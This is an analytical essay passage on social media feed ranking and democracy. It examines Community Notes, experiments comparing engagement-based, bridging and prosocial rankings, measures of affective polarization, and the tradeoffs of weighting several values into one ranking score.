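### Why agreement isn't truth

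The formula uses only ratings. If both camps share a false belief, a note that repeats it can earn a high helpfulness score, and a note that contradicts it probably won't. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe.

Note B may also be true. It could be a partisan jibe that the majority enjoy or a well-sourced correction that the minority refuse to accept. The ratings would look the same in both cases, so the method withholds the note either way. This matters most for claims tied to political identity, where a correction is unlikely to please both sides however good its evidence. Research cited in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) argues that Community Notes under-moderate polarizing content by design, and that this poses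 risks for elections.

Raters also respond to tone and clarity, so an accurate note that sounds combative can lose to a politer, less informative one. They may also coordinate. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that had made the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and the note lost its status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but there were at least twenty similar appeals. The new formula makes it harder for one camp to get a note approved, but a camp can still block a note by withholding its approval.

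Cross-camp agreement is still a useful signal of accuracy, because claims that hostile readers accept are probably more accurate on average than claims that only supporters have examined. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), a paper about letting AI systems propose notes, cites a study in which 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were judged entirely accurate. That figure does not measure how many accurate notes never appeared.

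### Effective notes that often come too late

Published notes appear to slow the spread of misleading posts. The same paper cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced spread by 62% on average and raised by 103% the odds that the author would delete the post. People also trust notes that explain what is wrong with a post more than they trust generic warning labels.

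The benefit depends heavily on timing. According to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about half, while those attached after 47 hours had little effect. One reason is that much of the spreading is over by then. Suppose a post would collect 1,000 reposts, half of what remains arriving every six hours, and a note cuts later reposts by 46%. A note after three hours prevents about 325 reposts, but one after twelve hours prevents only 115. (The post is invented.)

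Most proposed notes are never published. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) cites research in which only about 11.5% were published and the most active 10% of contributors wrote about 58% of notes. Some notes should not be published, so 11.5% isn't the share of misleading posts that receive a correction. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) finds that a very active minority of raters can also affect how stable the results are. Coverage matters as much as the effect of each note. If notes reached one misleading post in ten, all after twelve hours, the 11.5% reduction in the example above would be little more than 1% across all misleading posts.

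*The Laziness of the Crowd* adds that raters avoid effort, so plausible falsehoods that take work to check tend to go without notes. These falsehoods probably need notes most, since readers can recognise an absurd claim without help.

Crowds also depend on professional fact-checkers. Notes on claims that fact-checkers have already examined are twice as likely to cite fact-checks as other sources. The crowd is faster partly because fact-checkers have already done the research. Meta's *Community Notes* describes the company's own system, which also requires agreement between contributors who normally disagree. If enough contributors approve, Meta copies a note to identical or nearly identical posts, which should improve coverage without new research.

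Notes add information to a post but don't change the ranking formula. *It's the algorithm*, a field comparison of ways to deal with misinformation, concludes that researchers and platforms should now put more effort into changing the algorithms.

### Which feed leaves people better informed

A direct test of a ranking algorithm would measure people's beliefs before and after they read the feed. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) reports a small test of this kind with Americans, roughly half liberal and half conservative. About 500 people first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. About 1,000 others then stated their beliefs on each topic from 0 to 100, saw three posts about it, and stated their beliefs again.

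Three topics were forecasts whose outcome nobody yet knew, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. (It was.) The other three were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The researchers compared five ways of choosing the posts:

- at random;
- by the total number of upvotes and downvotes;
- by upvotes from the reader's own political side, which they call personalised engagement-based ranking;
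- by how evenly liberals and conservatives had upvoted the post, a form of bridging-based ranking;
- by upvotes from the other side and abstentions from the reader's own, which they call intelligence-based ranking because it may show people inconvenient facts.

They measured accuracy for individuals and for groups. Suppose two people put the chance of an event at 40 and 80 out of 100, and it happens, so the right answer is 100. Their individual squared errors are 3,600 and 400, an average of 2,000. Their average belief is 60, which has a squared error of 1,600. The difference of 400 is the variance of their beliefs. A feed can therefore make individuals more accurate on average by bringing their beliefs closer together, without improving the group's judgement.

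The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each version of the feed and counted how often one version's group had improved more than another's. Intelligence-based ranking did well against every version except one.

| Intelligence-based ranking against | Better group accuracy | Better individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
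| Total votes | 17% | 25% |

Personalised engagement-based ranking left users with the least accurate beliefs and the least consensus, yet they upvoted its posts most and rated them the most insightful. This is the experiment's clearest evidence against asking users to judge whether a feed informs them.

By contrast, readers of the version ranked by total votes found the posts less civil and more emotional than readers of any other version did, but it beat intelligence-based ranking on accuracy by a wide margin. Since ranking by total votes also counts engagement, the damage seems to come from showing people what their own side likes, and engagement as such may not be to blame. Some accounts of the experiment don't distinguish between these two kinds of engagement-based ranking. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized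 beliefs*, Burton says that the intelligence algorithm improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, but in the 2024 figures that is true only of the personalised version.

Bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement in 65% of comparisons, but less than the other three versions in most comparisons. The 2026 version of the paper, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, again reports only partial support for both alternatives. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports that the effects varied greatly from topic to topic.

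The accuracy results are fragile because they rely on only three forecasts. Two of the three events didn't happen, so a feed that made people generally more doubtful would have looked accurate. Each version had only about 200 readers, and groups of 100 drawn from them overlap heavily. The percentages in the table therefore describe these readers, not how likely the result is to recur. Three posts on a chosen topic are also very different from months of scrolling. The experiment is good evidence that people's approval of a feed and the accuracy of their beliefs can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't show which ranking would be best for a real platform.

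### What creators learn from the ranking

These experiments take the available posts as given, but people decide what to post partly by looking at what has succeeded. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that posters learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. This would explain how experiments can find little short-term persuasion while the quality of public information still declines. His article is a commentary rather than a new study, but Narayanan's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* cites evidence that American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention.

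A small engagement advantage could have a large effect if creators respond to it. Suppose 5% of news posts are low quality, and each month creators copy what worked, raising the ratio of low-quality to other posts by 7%. Low-quality posts would make up about 9% of the total after ten months and 29% after thirty. The 7% is borrowed from Mosleh and colleagues' engagement gap, but the other assumptions are invented. Real creators clearly don't behave this way, since platforms had ranked by engagement for years before January 2024 and reliable news was still far more common. Clementson's mechanism is plausible, but something must be limiting it. Newspapers have reputations to protect, and many posters care about more than likes.

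Penalties could in principle teach creators not to post misleading content. Community Notes make authors more likely to delete a misleading post, yet *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* finds no detectable change in what they post later. A note arrives after the post has received most of its attention, so the author may still have reason to consider the post a success.

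A standard experiment would miss an effect on what creators publish, just as it misses damage to public life, because both groups of users choose from the same posts. Testing Clementson's argument would require changing the ranking for most of the audience that a set of creators depends on, such as all users in one country or language, and then tracking what those creators publish.

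## Measuring the health of a democracy

A platform that wants its feed to be good for democracy has to decide what a good democracy is before it can choose a measure. Two people who agree on every fact about a country can still disagree about whether its democracy is healthy. One may be pleased that turnout rose at the last election, while the other worries about how much the two political sides have come to hate each other.

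### Four theories and what each would count

Most of the work on this question concerns news recommenders, which publishers use to choose stories for each reader. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, argues that different theories of democracy call for different recommenders. In the liberal theories she describes, voting is the central democratic act, and people may choose entertainment over politics between elections, provided they know enough to vote. The press should act as a "burglar alarm" that warns people of acute problems, but it needn't keep everyone informed about everything. A liberal recommender may put the most popular opinions first, since nobody has a right to an audience, but it must not deliberately exclude an opinion or manipulate people's political choices.

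Participatory theorists want citizens to take an active part in public life. Deliberative theorists care most about how people argue, and hope that decisions will come from people exchanging reasons and listening to one another. Agonistic theorists doubt that reasoning will ever settle the deepest disagreements. They think a healthy democracy gives opponents a fair way to fight hard while accepting each other's right to fight. Sax (2022) argues in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* that research on news recommenders draws too narrowly on liberal and deliberative theories and often ignores agonism.

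| Theory | What matters most | A possible measure | What the measure could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Free choice and equal rights | Whether users can choose their sources, and whether any opinion is shut out | Choices that the feed has itself shaped |
| Participatory | Taking part | Turnout, petitions, attendance at meetings | Whether people knew what they were voting for |
| Deliberative | Reasoned exchange | How many posts give reasons, and whether people see opposing arguments | Polite discussions that leave some groups out |
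| Agonistic | Fair conflict | Whether opponents accept each other's right to compete, and whether weaker groups get a hearing | Conflicts that never reach the platform |

The theories can lead to opposite judgments of the same feed. Suppose a town is about to lose its hospital, and a ranking change fills local feeds with furious posts about it. Turnout at the next council election rises from 35% to 50%, the nurses finally get a hearing, and supporters and opponents of the closure stop speaking to each other. A participatory theorist would probably call the change a success, while a deliberative theorist would probably call it a failure. An agonistic theorist would welcome the nurses' hearing but ask whether the two sides still accept each other as legitimate opponents. A liberal theorist would ask whether people had chosen to see the posts.

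*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) bases its measures of news diversity on liberal, participatory, deliberative and critical theories of democracy. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) concludes that there is arguably no single right way to approach diversity, and *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) notes that democratic values are diffuse and sometimes impossible to measure directly.

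### Why no single user can report it

Suppose a country has ten important news stories one day, and every user reads five and enjoys them. In one version of the feed, everyone reads the same five. In the other, half the users read the first five and half read the other five. Each person's clicks and survey answers look equally good in both versions, but in the second, two people picked at random have only a 50% chance of having read any of the same stories. A platform can detect this difference only by comparing users with each other.

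A platform could also ask users whether their democracy is working well, but their answers would depend partly on whether their party had just won and partly on what the feed had shown them. If a feed hid the news that officials had rigged an election, users might report more confidence in their democracy. A satisfied viewer of a flat-Earth video makes a similar mistake, but no one person could answer the question about democracy from their own experience. For example, whether the losers of an election accept the result depends on what millions of people do together.

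Researchers usually choose attitudes that they think a democracy needs, survey many people about them, and average the answers. These averages describe individuals and may not show whether the democracy itself is healthy.

### How warmly people feel about the other side

The most common of these measures is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. It differs from disagreement over issues such as abortion or gun control, since people can disagree strongly and still like each other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Somebody who gives their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45 points. In surveys, researchers may also ask people how comfortable they would be with friends from each party.

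In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a large American experiment, the average thermometer gap was about 40 points. According to the paper, the gap in the United States grew by about 0.6 points a year over four decades.

The gap can also shrink in two ways. It falls to 35 if the person in the example either warms to the other party by ten points or cools towards their own by ten. A deliberative theorist might welcome the first change more than the second, which could mean that the person has given up on politics.

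Scholars disagree about whether the gap harms democracy. Studies that Stray and colleagues cite link affective polarization to political intolerance, weaker support for democratic norms and democratic backsliding (the gradual erosion of elections, courts and other checks on power). Polarization could plausibly contribute to these harms, because people who think the other party is dangerous may forgive their own leaders for bending the rules to keep it out of power. But much of this evidence is correlational, and backsliding may instead cause polarization, since a government that attacks the courts gives its opponents good reason to dislike it.

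Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) tested the claim that affective polarization undermines democratic norms by changing how people felt about the other party and measuring the effects on their political attitudes. They found little sign that warmer feelings made people more protective of democratic norms or readier to hold their own side to account. A brief experimental change in feelings may not capture the effects of decades of growing hostility, and hostility among party leaders may matter more than hostility among voters. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat a small fall in the thermometer gap as proof that democracy has improved. The gap may be worth reducing for other reasons, such as keeping friendships across party lines, but those concern social life more than the working of a democracy.

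### From a survey scale to a ranking score

A feed ranks posts, and a thermometer measures people, so a platform needs some way to get from one to the other. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, start with a scale that political scientists had already developed to measure anti-democratic attitudes. It has eight parts:

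- animosity towards the other party
- approval of undemocratic practices
- approval of violence for a party's ends
- willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates
- resistance to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- a wish to keep a social distance from the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of facts that have become political

Jia and colleagues rewrote each part as an instruction for rating posts. GPT-4 estimates how far each post promotes each of the eight attitudes, and the eight scores add up to a single total. A feed can then rank posts with high totals lower, replace them or attach a warning. The researchers call this kind of scoring a societal objective function.

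The first online experiment used ratings by people. In it, 1,380 Democrats and Republicans saw either a version of a prepared feed of political posts or no feed. Compared with an engagement-based feed, partisan animosity was 0.25 standard deviations lower when high-scoring posts were moved down and 0.20 standard deviations lower when they were replaced. The paper reports no such reduction for warnings. Participants didn't rate the two successful feeds as worse, engage with them less or see them as a threat to free speech. GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human ones, and a second experiment with 558 people found the same reduction of 0.25 standard deviations when GPT-4 did the rating.

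Adding up the eight scores gives all eight attitudes equal weight. On an invented scale of 0 to 2 for each attitude, a calm post that praises a president for ignoring a court ruling might get 2 for undemocratic practices and 1 for undemocratic candidates, for a total of 3. A rant about how stupid the other party's voters are might get 2 for animosity, 2 for social distance, 1 for distrust and 1 for biased evaluation, for a total of 6. The feed would demote the rant more, although many people would consider the calm post more dangerous.

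The scale also favours some theories of democracy over others. It counts opposition to cooperation between the parties as anti-democratic, but an agonistic theorist may see refusal to compromise as ordinary politics. The method has the advantage that anyone can read its eight instructions and object to one of them, which is much harder when a value is hidden in the weight a recommender gives to replies.

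The 0.25 sd estimate probably overstates the effect of a real feed, because participants saw only political posts and answered questions soon afterwards. On real platforms, political posts are mixed with posts on topics such as birthdays and football, and people have months to forget what they read.

### Switching the ranking off, and on

The simplest field experiments replace a platform's ranking with a chronological feed. Guess and others did this with Meta on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. Users who got the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms but saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, so the ranking had apparently been keeping some untrustworthy content out. Their polarization and other political attitudes didn't detectably change. Related Meta experiments that removed reshared posts or showed people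 less from like-minded sources also left polarization unchanged.

A feed algorithm's effects on a user may persist after a researcher switches it off. Gauthier and colleagues point out that many people overlooked this when they concluded that feed algorithms have little political effect. Their seven-week experiment on X in 2023 tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, by randomly assigning users to an algorithmic or chronological feed. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 76% had previously been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

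Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and viewed Ukraine's president less favourably. The shift on an index of all these opinions was 0.12 standard deviations, and it seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents.

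Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimated change was 0.017 sd in the conservative direction, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a shift back of 0.12 sd. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts and 27% more posts by political activists, but 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds after they switched back. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

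This is good evidence that a ranking can have effects that continue after it is switched off, but the researchers inferred this from two groups rather than by switching the ranking on and then off for the same people. People in one group had chosen the chronological feed themselves and may differ from the other group in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the algorithm promoted the most engaging political content, which happened to be conservative.

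Affective polarization didn't change, so a platform that used it as the only measure of democratic health would have concluded that the algorithm was harmless. A liberal might still object that a private company's ranking was shifting people's views on a war and a prosecution without their knowledge, and would object equally if they had moved left. A deliberative theorist might worry more that activists were replacing reporters.

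### Demoting hostile posts

Other researchers have kept the ranking but changed what it promotes. Piccardi and others (2025), in *Science*, used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. Jia and colleagues had done much the same in a prepared feed. According to Stray and colleagues, people whose feeds demoted such posts scored 2.1 points better on the thermometer after ten days.

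Brady and others (2026) could go further because they used Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, they assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic posts and people who post extremely often. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-based feed showed much more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one. The largest increases were roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

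People using the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. A summary of the paper *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* puts the difference after the election at about 4.5 points. This measures how much dislike people think others feel. It may matter for democracy in its own right, because someone who expects hostility has less reason to start a conversation. The summary reports only small, non-significant increases in participants' own political sectarianism and no detectable change in how extreme their opinions were.

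The engagement-based feed also made people worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts. Accounts of the study conflict on whether people overestimated or underestimated that acceptance. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, but according to the summary, they underestimated how tolerant others were.

The diversified feed reduced toxic content and improved these judgements but didn't significantly reduce animosity. Its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement-based feed did, possibly because few people want toxic posts. According to the summary, only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the most active 5% produced 75% of that engagement. However, Bluesky's users lean left, so many of them may rarely encounter the other side there.

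### Five feeds on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the broadest of these experiments. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose new rankings, had a panel of judges select three, and added two of their own. A browser extension sent each participant's posts from Facebook, X and Reddit to the team's server, which changed the feed before the person saw it. The team assigned people at random to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

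- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if software rated them as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned, or if they told a personal story.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and moved posts down for insults, threats, moral outrage and scapegoating.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative expressing support for a Democrat.
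- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model thought both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings, up to 15% of the feed, with equal shares from left and right and the rest from moderate sources.

Stray and colleagues say they wanted to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it, and they cite agonistic theory to support this aim. They planned to judge the five feeds mainly by their combined results. Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the thermometer gap, which is part of that measure, narrowed by about 1.5 points. They compare this with two and a half years of the long-run increase in polarization.

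That comparison makes the effect sound more certain than it is. The change in the overall index was significant at the usual 5% level, but the 1.5-point change alone wasn't. Participants seemed to warm to the other party and cool towards their own by similar amounts, though neither change was significant alone. The estimate for the index and its standard error imply a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a simple correction for the ten main outcomes the team had planned to test. But all five feeds moved polarization in the same direction, which is mildly reassuring even though they shared one control group.

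People reported worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and this result would remain statistically significant after the correction. The survey items covered whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen something "bad for the world". Wellbeing didn't change, and the margin of error is narrow enough that a gain as large as the one from leaving Facebook is unlikely. Support for partisan violence and empathy for the other party didn't change either, but general trust in other people rose slightly.

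There was no average effect on news knowledge, even for *Add News*. Knowledge fell by 0.147 sd among participants who weren't Democrats and rose slightly among Democrats. But the team compared many subgroups, so this difference may be due to chance and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The five feeds had different results. A dagger marks effects that are significant at the 5% level.

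| Feed | Polarization (sd) | Reported experience (sd) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Add News* | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
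| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks the most promising because it reduced polarization without a significant loss in reported experience. But the experiment was too small to distinguish the feeds' effects from one another, so their order in the table could easily change in a repeat. *Diverse Approval*, the feed most like Community Notes, had the smallest effect on polarization. Unlike Community Notes, it used a language model's predictions instead of real ratings, and the team did not systematically check those predictions.

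### Who dropped out, and what the extension couldn't reach

The team screened more than 250,000 people. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, and the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week formed the official sample. Only 5,700 answered the pre-election survey, and 3,739, about 40% of the sample, answered the last survey in January 2025. The researchers had hoped to keep up to 80% of the people they recruited.

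Dropouts would bias the comparison if the new feeds drove away a particular kind of person, such as those who most dislike hearing from the other party. The researchers found no sign of this. People left at about the same rate in every group, including after adjustment for their initial polarization and other characteristics. The researchers couldn't check characteristics they hadn't measured, and people willing to keep such an extension for months may also differ from everybody else. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

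The experiment ran for six months, but the last survey came earlier. *Uprank Bridging* and its variant had been running for about four months by then, and the other three feeds for about three months, or slightly less on Facebook.

The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones kept showing the normal feeds. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop, but on average they spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, three on X and two on Reddit. If a person spent half their social media time on a phone, the experiment changed only half of what they saw, which would probably weaken any effect on their attitudes.

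### Without sacrificing engagement?

The paper's subtitle describes the result as "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". In the combined results, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day, time on Reddit fell by 0.20, and time on X rose by 0.32. Daily use was low to begin with, so these changes amount to drops of roughly 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a rise of about 11% on X.

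The combined figures also seem to describe fewer than five feeds, since they almost exactly match the results for the two *Uprank Bridging* feeds alone. The simple average of the five separate effects on time spent on X is only 0.13 minutes, because *Diverse Approval* reduced time there by half a minute. The statistical method probably explains the match. It compares people who joined on the same date and, on a given day, have been in the new phase for the same time, but it counts the control group's time in that phase from when the first two feeds began. People given the three later feeds would then have almost nobody in the control group to be compared with.

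For the two feeds that significantly reduced polarization, the paper reports almost no change in total time across the three platforms. Adding up the separate effects gives slightly larger but still small losses, of 0.11 minutes a day for *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* and 0.23 for *Add News*. But both feeds reduced desktop time on Facebook by about 7%, and because the platforms belong to different companies, a gain on X would not make up for Facebook's loss.

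The subtitle is therefore fair as a general claim that polarization can fall without a large overall loss of engagement, and the result on X is good evidence that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximize the time people spend there. But the subtitle is too strong as a promise to any particular platform. The extension changed all three feeds at once, so some people may have moved from one site to another. Others may have moved to their phones, where their time wasn't measured. Time spent is also a weak measure of satisfaction, and on average users reported a slightly worse experience.

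### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Where and how long | What changed | Affective polarization | What else moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and others | Facebook and Instagram, three months | Chronological feed | No detectable change | Less time, more untrustworthy content |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, seven weeks | Algorithm switched on or off | No detectable change | Opinions moved right when switched on |
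| Piccardi and others | X, ten days | Hostile posts moved down | Better by 2.1 points | |
| Brady and others | Bluesky, eight weeks | Engagement-based or diversified feed | Little sign of change in people's own feelings | Perceived hostility rose under engagement-based ranking |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, six months | Five new feeds | Down 0.027 sd | Reported experience slightly worse |

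The clearest difference between the studies is what the researchers changed. A chronological feed removes the ranking's quality terms along with its preference for engaging posts, and it doesn't select for civility. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives this as the most likely reason its results differ from Meta's. Showing people more posts from the other side may also do little to reduce polarization if those posts are the other side's angriest.

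The platform and the person's history also matter. Much of the conversation on X is about politics, so there is more political material to rank. In the Challenge, the estimated fall in polarization was only 0.015 sd, and not significant, among participants who hadn't used X just before the new feeds began. That group was smaller, so the difference may be due to chance. The persistence that Gauthier and colleagues describe may help explain why opinions on Facebook and Instagram didn't change when Meta turned the ranking off, but it can't explain why switching on X's algorithm didn't change affective polarization.

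The results also conflict less than they seem to. Gauthier and colleagues describe their finding on partisanship and affective polarization as a precise zero, but the published p-value implies a plausible range of about −0.04 to +0.03 sd for the effect of switching the algorithm on. The Challenge's effect of 0.027 sd would fit inside that range, though the two studies combine their questions differently. The evidence is consistent with feeds having small effects on how people feel about the other party. Researchers have detected such effects both when they demoted hostile posts and when they only added reliable news, but an experiment with too few participants could easily miss them.

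The Challenge also provides weak evidence for Broockman, Kalla and Westwood in the dispute over affective polarization. Feelings improved slightly, by 0.027 sd, but support for violence didn't fall, which is what one would expect if they were right. The evidence is weak because such a small change in feelings might produce an even smaller change in attitudes to violence, which no experiment of this size could detect.

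### When everybody's feed changes

In all these experiments, participants were scattered among millions of people whose feeds stayed the same. If a platform changed the ranking for everyone, each person would also be affected by what the change did to other people.

Suppose a new ranking reduces a person's thermometer gap by 1.5 points through what it shows them. Suppose also that whenever the people they follow become less hostile by one point, and post accordingly, the person's own gap falls by another 0.4 points. (The 0.4 is invented.) The first reduction of 1.5 leads to a second of 0.6, then 0.24 and so on. If d is the direct effect and r is the part that passes from person to person, then

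total effect = d / (1 − r) = 1.5 / (1 − 0.4) = 2.5 points

An experiment on scattered individuals would measure only the 1.5. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, citing evidence that less polarized people like and share less polarizing posts. They also expect journalists and politicians to adapt to the new ranking, as other creators do. Both expectations are reasonable, but nobody has measured r for a feed like theirs.

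A platform-wide change could also do harm that the experiments would miss. Suppose a new feed demotes moral outrage while activists are organising a protest against a real injustice. If one user in a thousand has the new feed, nearly everyone still sees the activists' posts and the protest goes ahead, but if every user has it, the protest may never happen. The experiment would record calmer users and no loss in both cases. A participatory or agonistic theorist would count the missing protest as serious damage, especially if the protesters had no other way to be heard.

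The effects also reach people who don't use the platform. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that journalists and politicians bring what they find on X into newspapers and parliamentary debates. Someone who has never used X may hear about an issue because X's algorithm promoted it. In an experiment on individuals, this indirect exposure would reach the control group as much as the treatment group.

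A platform could better estimate how its feed affects democracy by changing the feed for whole regions and comparing turnout, trust and affective polarization between them. This would capture much of the influence that neighbours have on each other, though people also follow accounts from other regions. The method doesn't work for national outcomes, such as whether the losers of a presidential election accept the result, because there is only one outcome for the whole country and no way to observe what would have happened with a different feed.

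## Writing several values into one ranking objective

Suppose a platform had a usable score for everything it wanted from a post: how likely people are to act on it, whether they would call it worth their time, whether it is accurate, and whether people who usually disagree with each other would approve of it. The platform would still have to combine the four scores into one, because a feed shows posts in a single order.

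### Two posts and four scores

In an invented example, post A is an angry rumour about a town council, post B is a clear explanation of the council's budget, and each post has scores from 0 to 1.

| | Engagement | Worth | Accuracy | Bridging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Post B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Let w be the share of the total weight that goes to engagement, and suppose the other three scores divide the rest equally. Those three scores average 0.3 for A and about 0.733 for B, so:

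score of A = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w)

score of B = 0.5w + 0.733(1 − w)

Post A is ahead by 0.4 on engagement and behind by about 0.433 on everything else, so it ranks first when 0.4w is greater than 0.433(1 − w). This happens when w, the weight on engagement, is above about 52%. At a weight of 60%, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.59, but at 40%, B ranks first with 0.64 to A's 0.54.

Two engineers could agree on all eight scores and still disagree about whether w should be 40% or 60%. A platform can use data to settle this only if it first chooses a further goal, such as bringing people back. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe thought that the best weights for retention would favour actions that take time or effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post. But if a platform chose weights only for retention, accuracy would count only as far as it increased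 return visits, and its weight would be zero if it had no effect on them. Platforms have other reasons to care about quality, including advertisers, regulators, the press and their own ethics, but none of these determines a specific weight.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) models each predicted behaviour as the sum of the item's true value to the user, the user's bias towards that behaviour, random error in the prediction, and the producer's effort to provoke the behaviour. A good weight therefore depends on how reliably a behaviour can be predicted and how easily it can be provoked, as well as how closely it tracks value. Comments, for example, might track value well but be too rare to predict reliably, or too easy to provoke. In the model, true value is what the user would think of the item on reflection, so the model applies once a platform has accepted that goal. It does not cover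 how much the user's judgement should count against accuracy or the health of a democracy.

The 52% also depends on how the scores are scaled. Suppose hardly any post scores above 0.6 for bridging, so the team stretches that scale to make 0.6 equal 1. A now needs 58% of the weight on engagement to rank first, although the posts haven't changed. An equal split between three scores is therefore equal only for the scales the team chose.

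Scores can also overlap. A 2020 Facebook study of comments, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that content engaging a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. If accuracy and bridging mostly rise and fall together, giving each a third of the non-engagement weight double-counts whatever they share.

The division of weight among worth, accuracy and bridging makes little difference to A and B, because B scores higher on all three, but it matters more when the values conflict. Suppose post C is a well-sourced investigation into a popular politician, with scores of 0.7 for engagement, 0.8 for worth, 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for bridging. If engagement has 40% of the weight and the others have 20% each, B and C tie at 0.64. Moving five percentage points of weight from bridging to accuracy puts C first, and moving five the other way puts it second. A deliberative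 theorist and an agonistic theorist might well disagree about which way to move them.

### Weighted sums and fixed minimums

With a fixed minimum for accuracy, high engagement can't make up for poor accuracy, as it can in a weighted sum. If a platform only recommends posts with an accuracy score of at least 0.6, it won't recommend post A, no matter how many people would have clicked on it.

A fixed minimum can treat nearly identical posts very differently. If the minimum accuracy score is 0.6, a post that scores 0.59 disappears while one that scores 0.61 suffers no penalty. Measurement errors therefore matter most near the minimum. If the accuracy model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a post that deserves 0.65 will fall below 0.6 about 31% of the time. Posts also gain nothing from being more accurate than the minimum requires. Several minimums together can exclude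 most posts. If half of all posts pass each of three unrelated tests, only one in eight passes all three.

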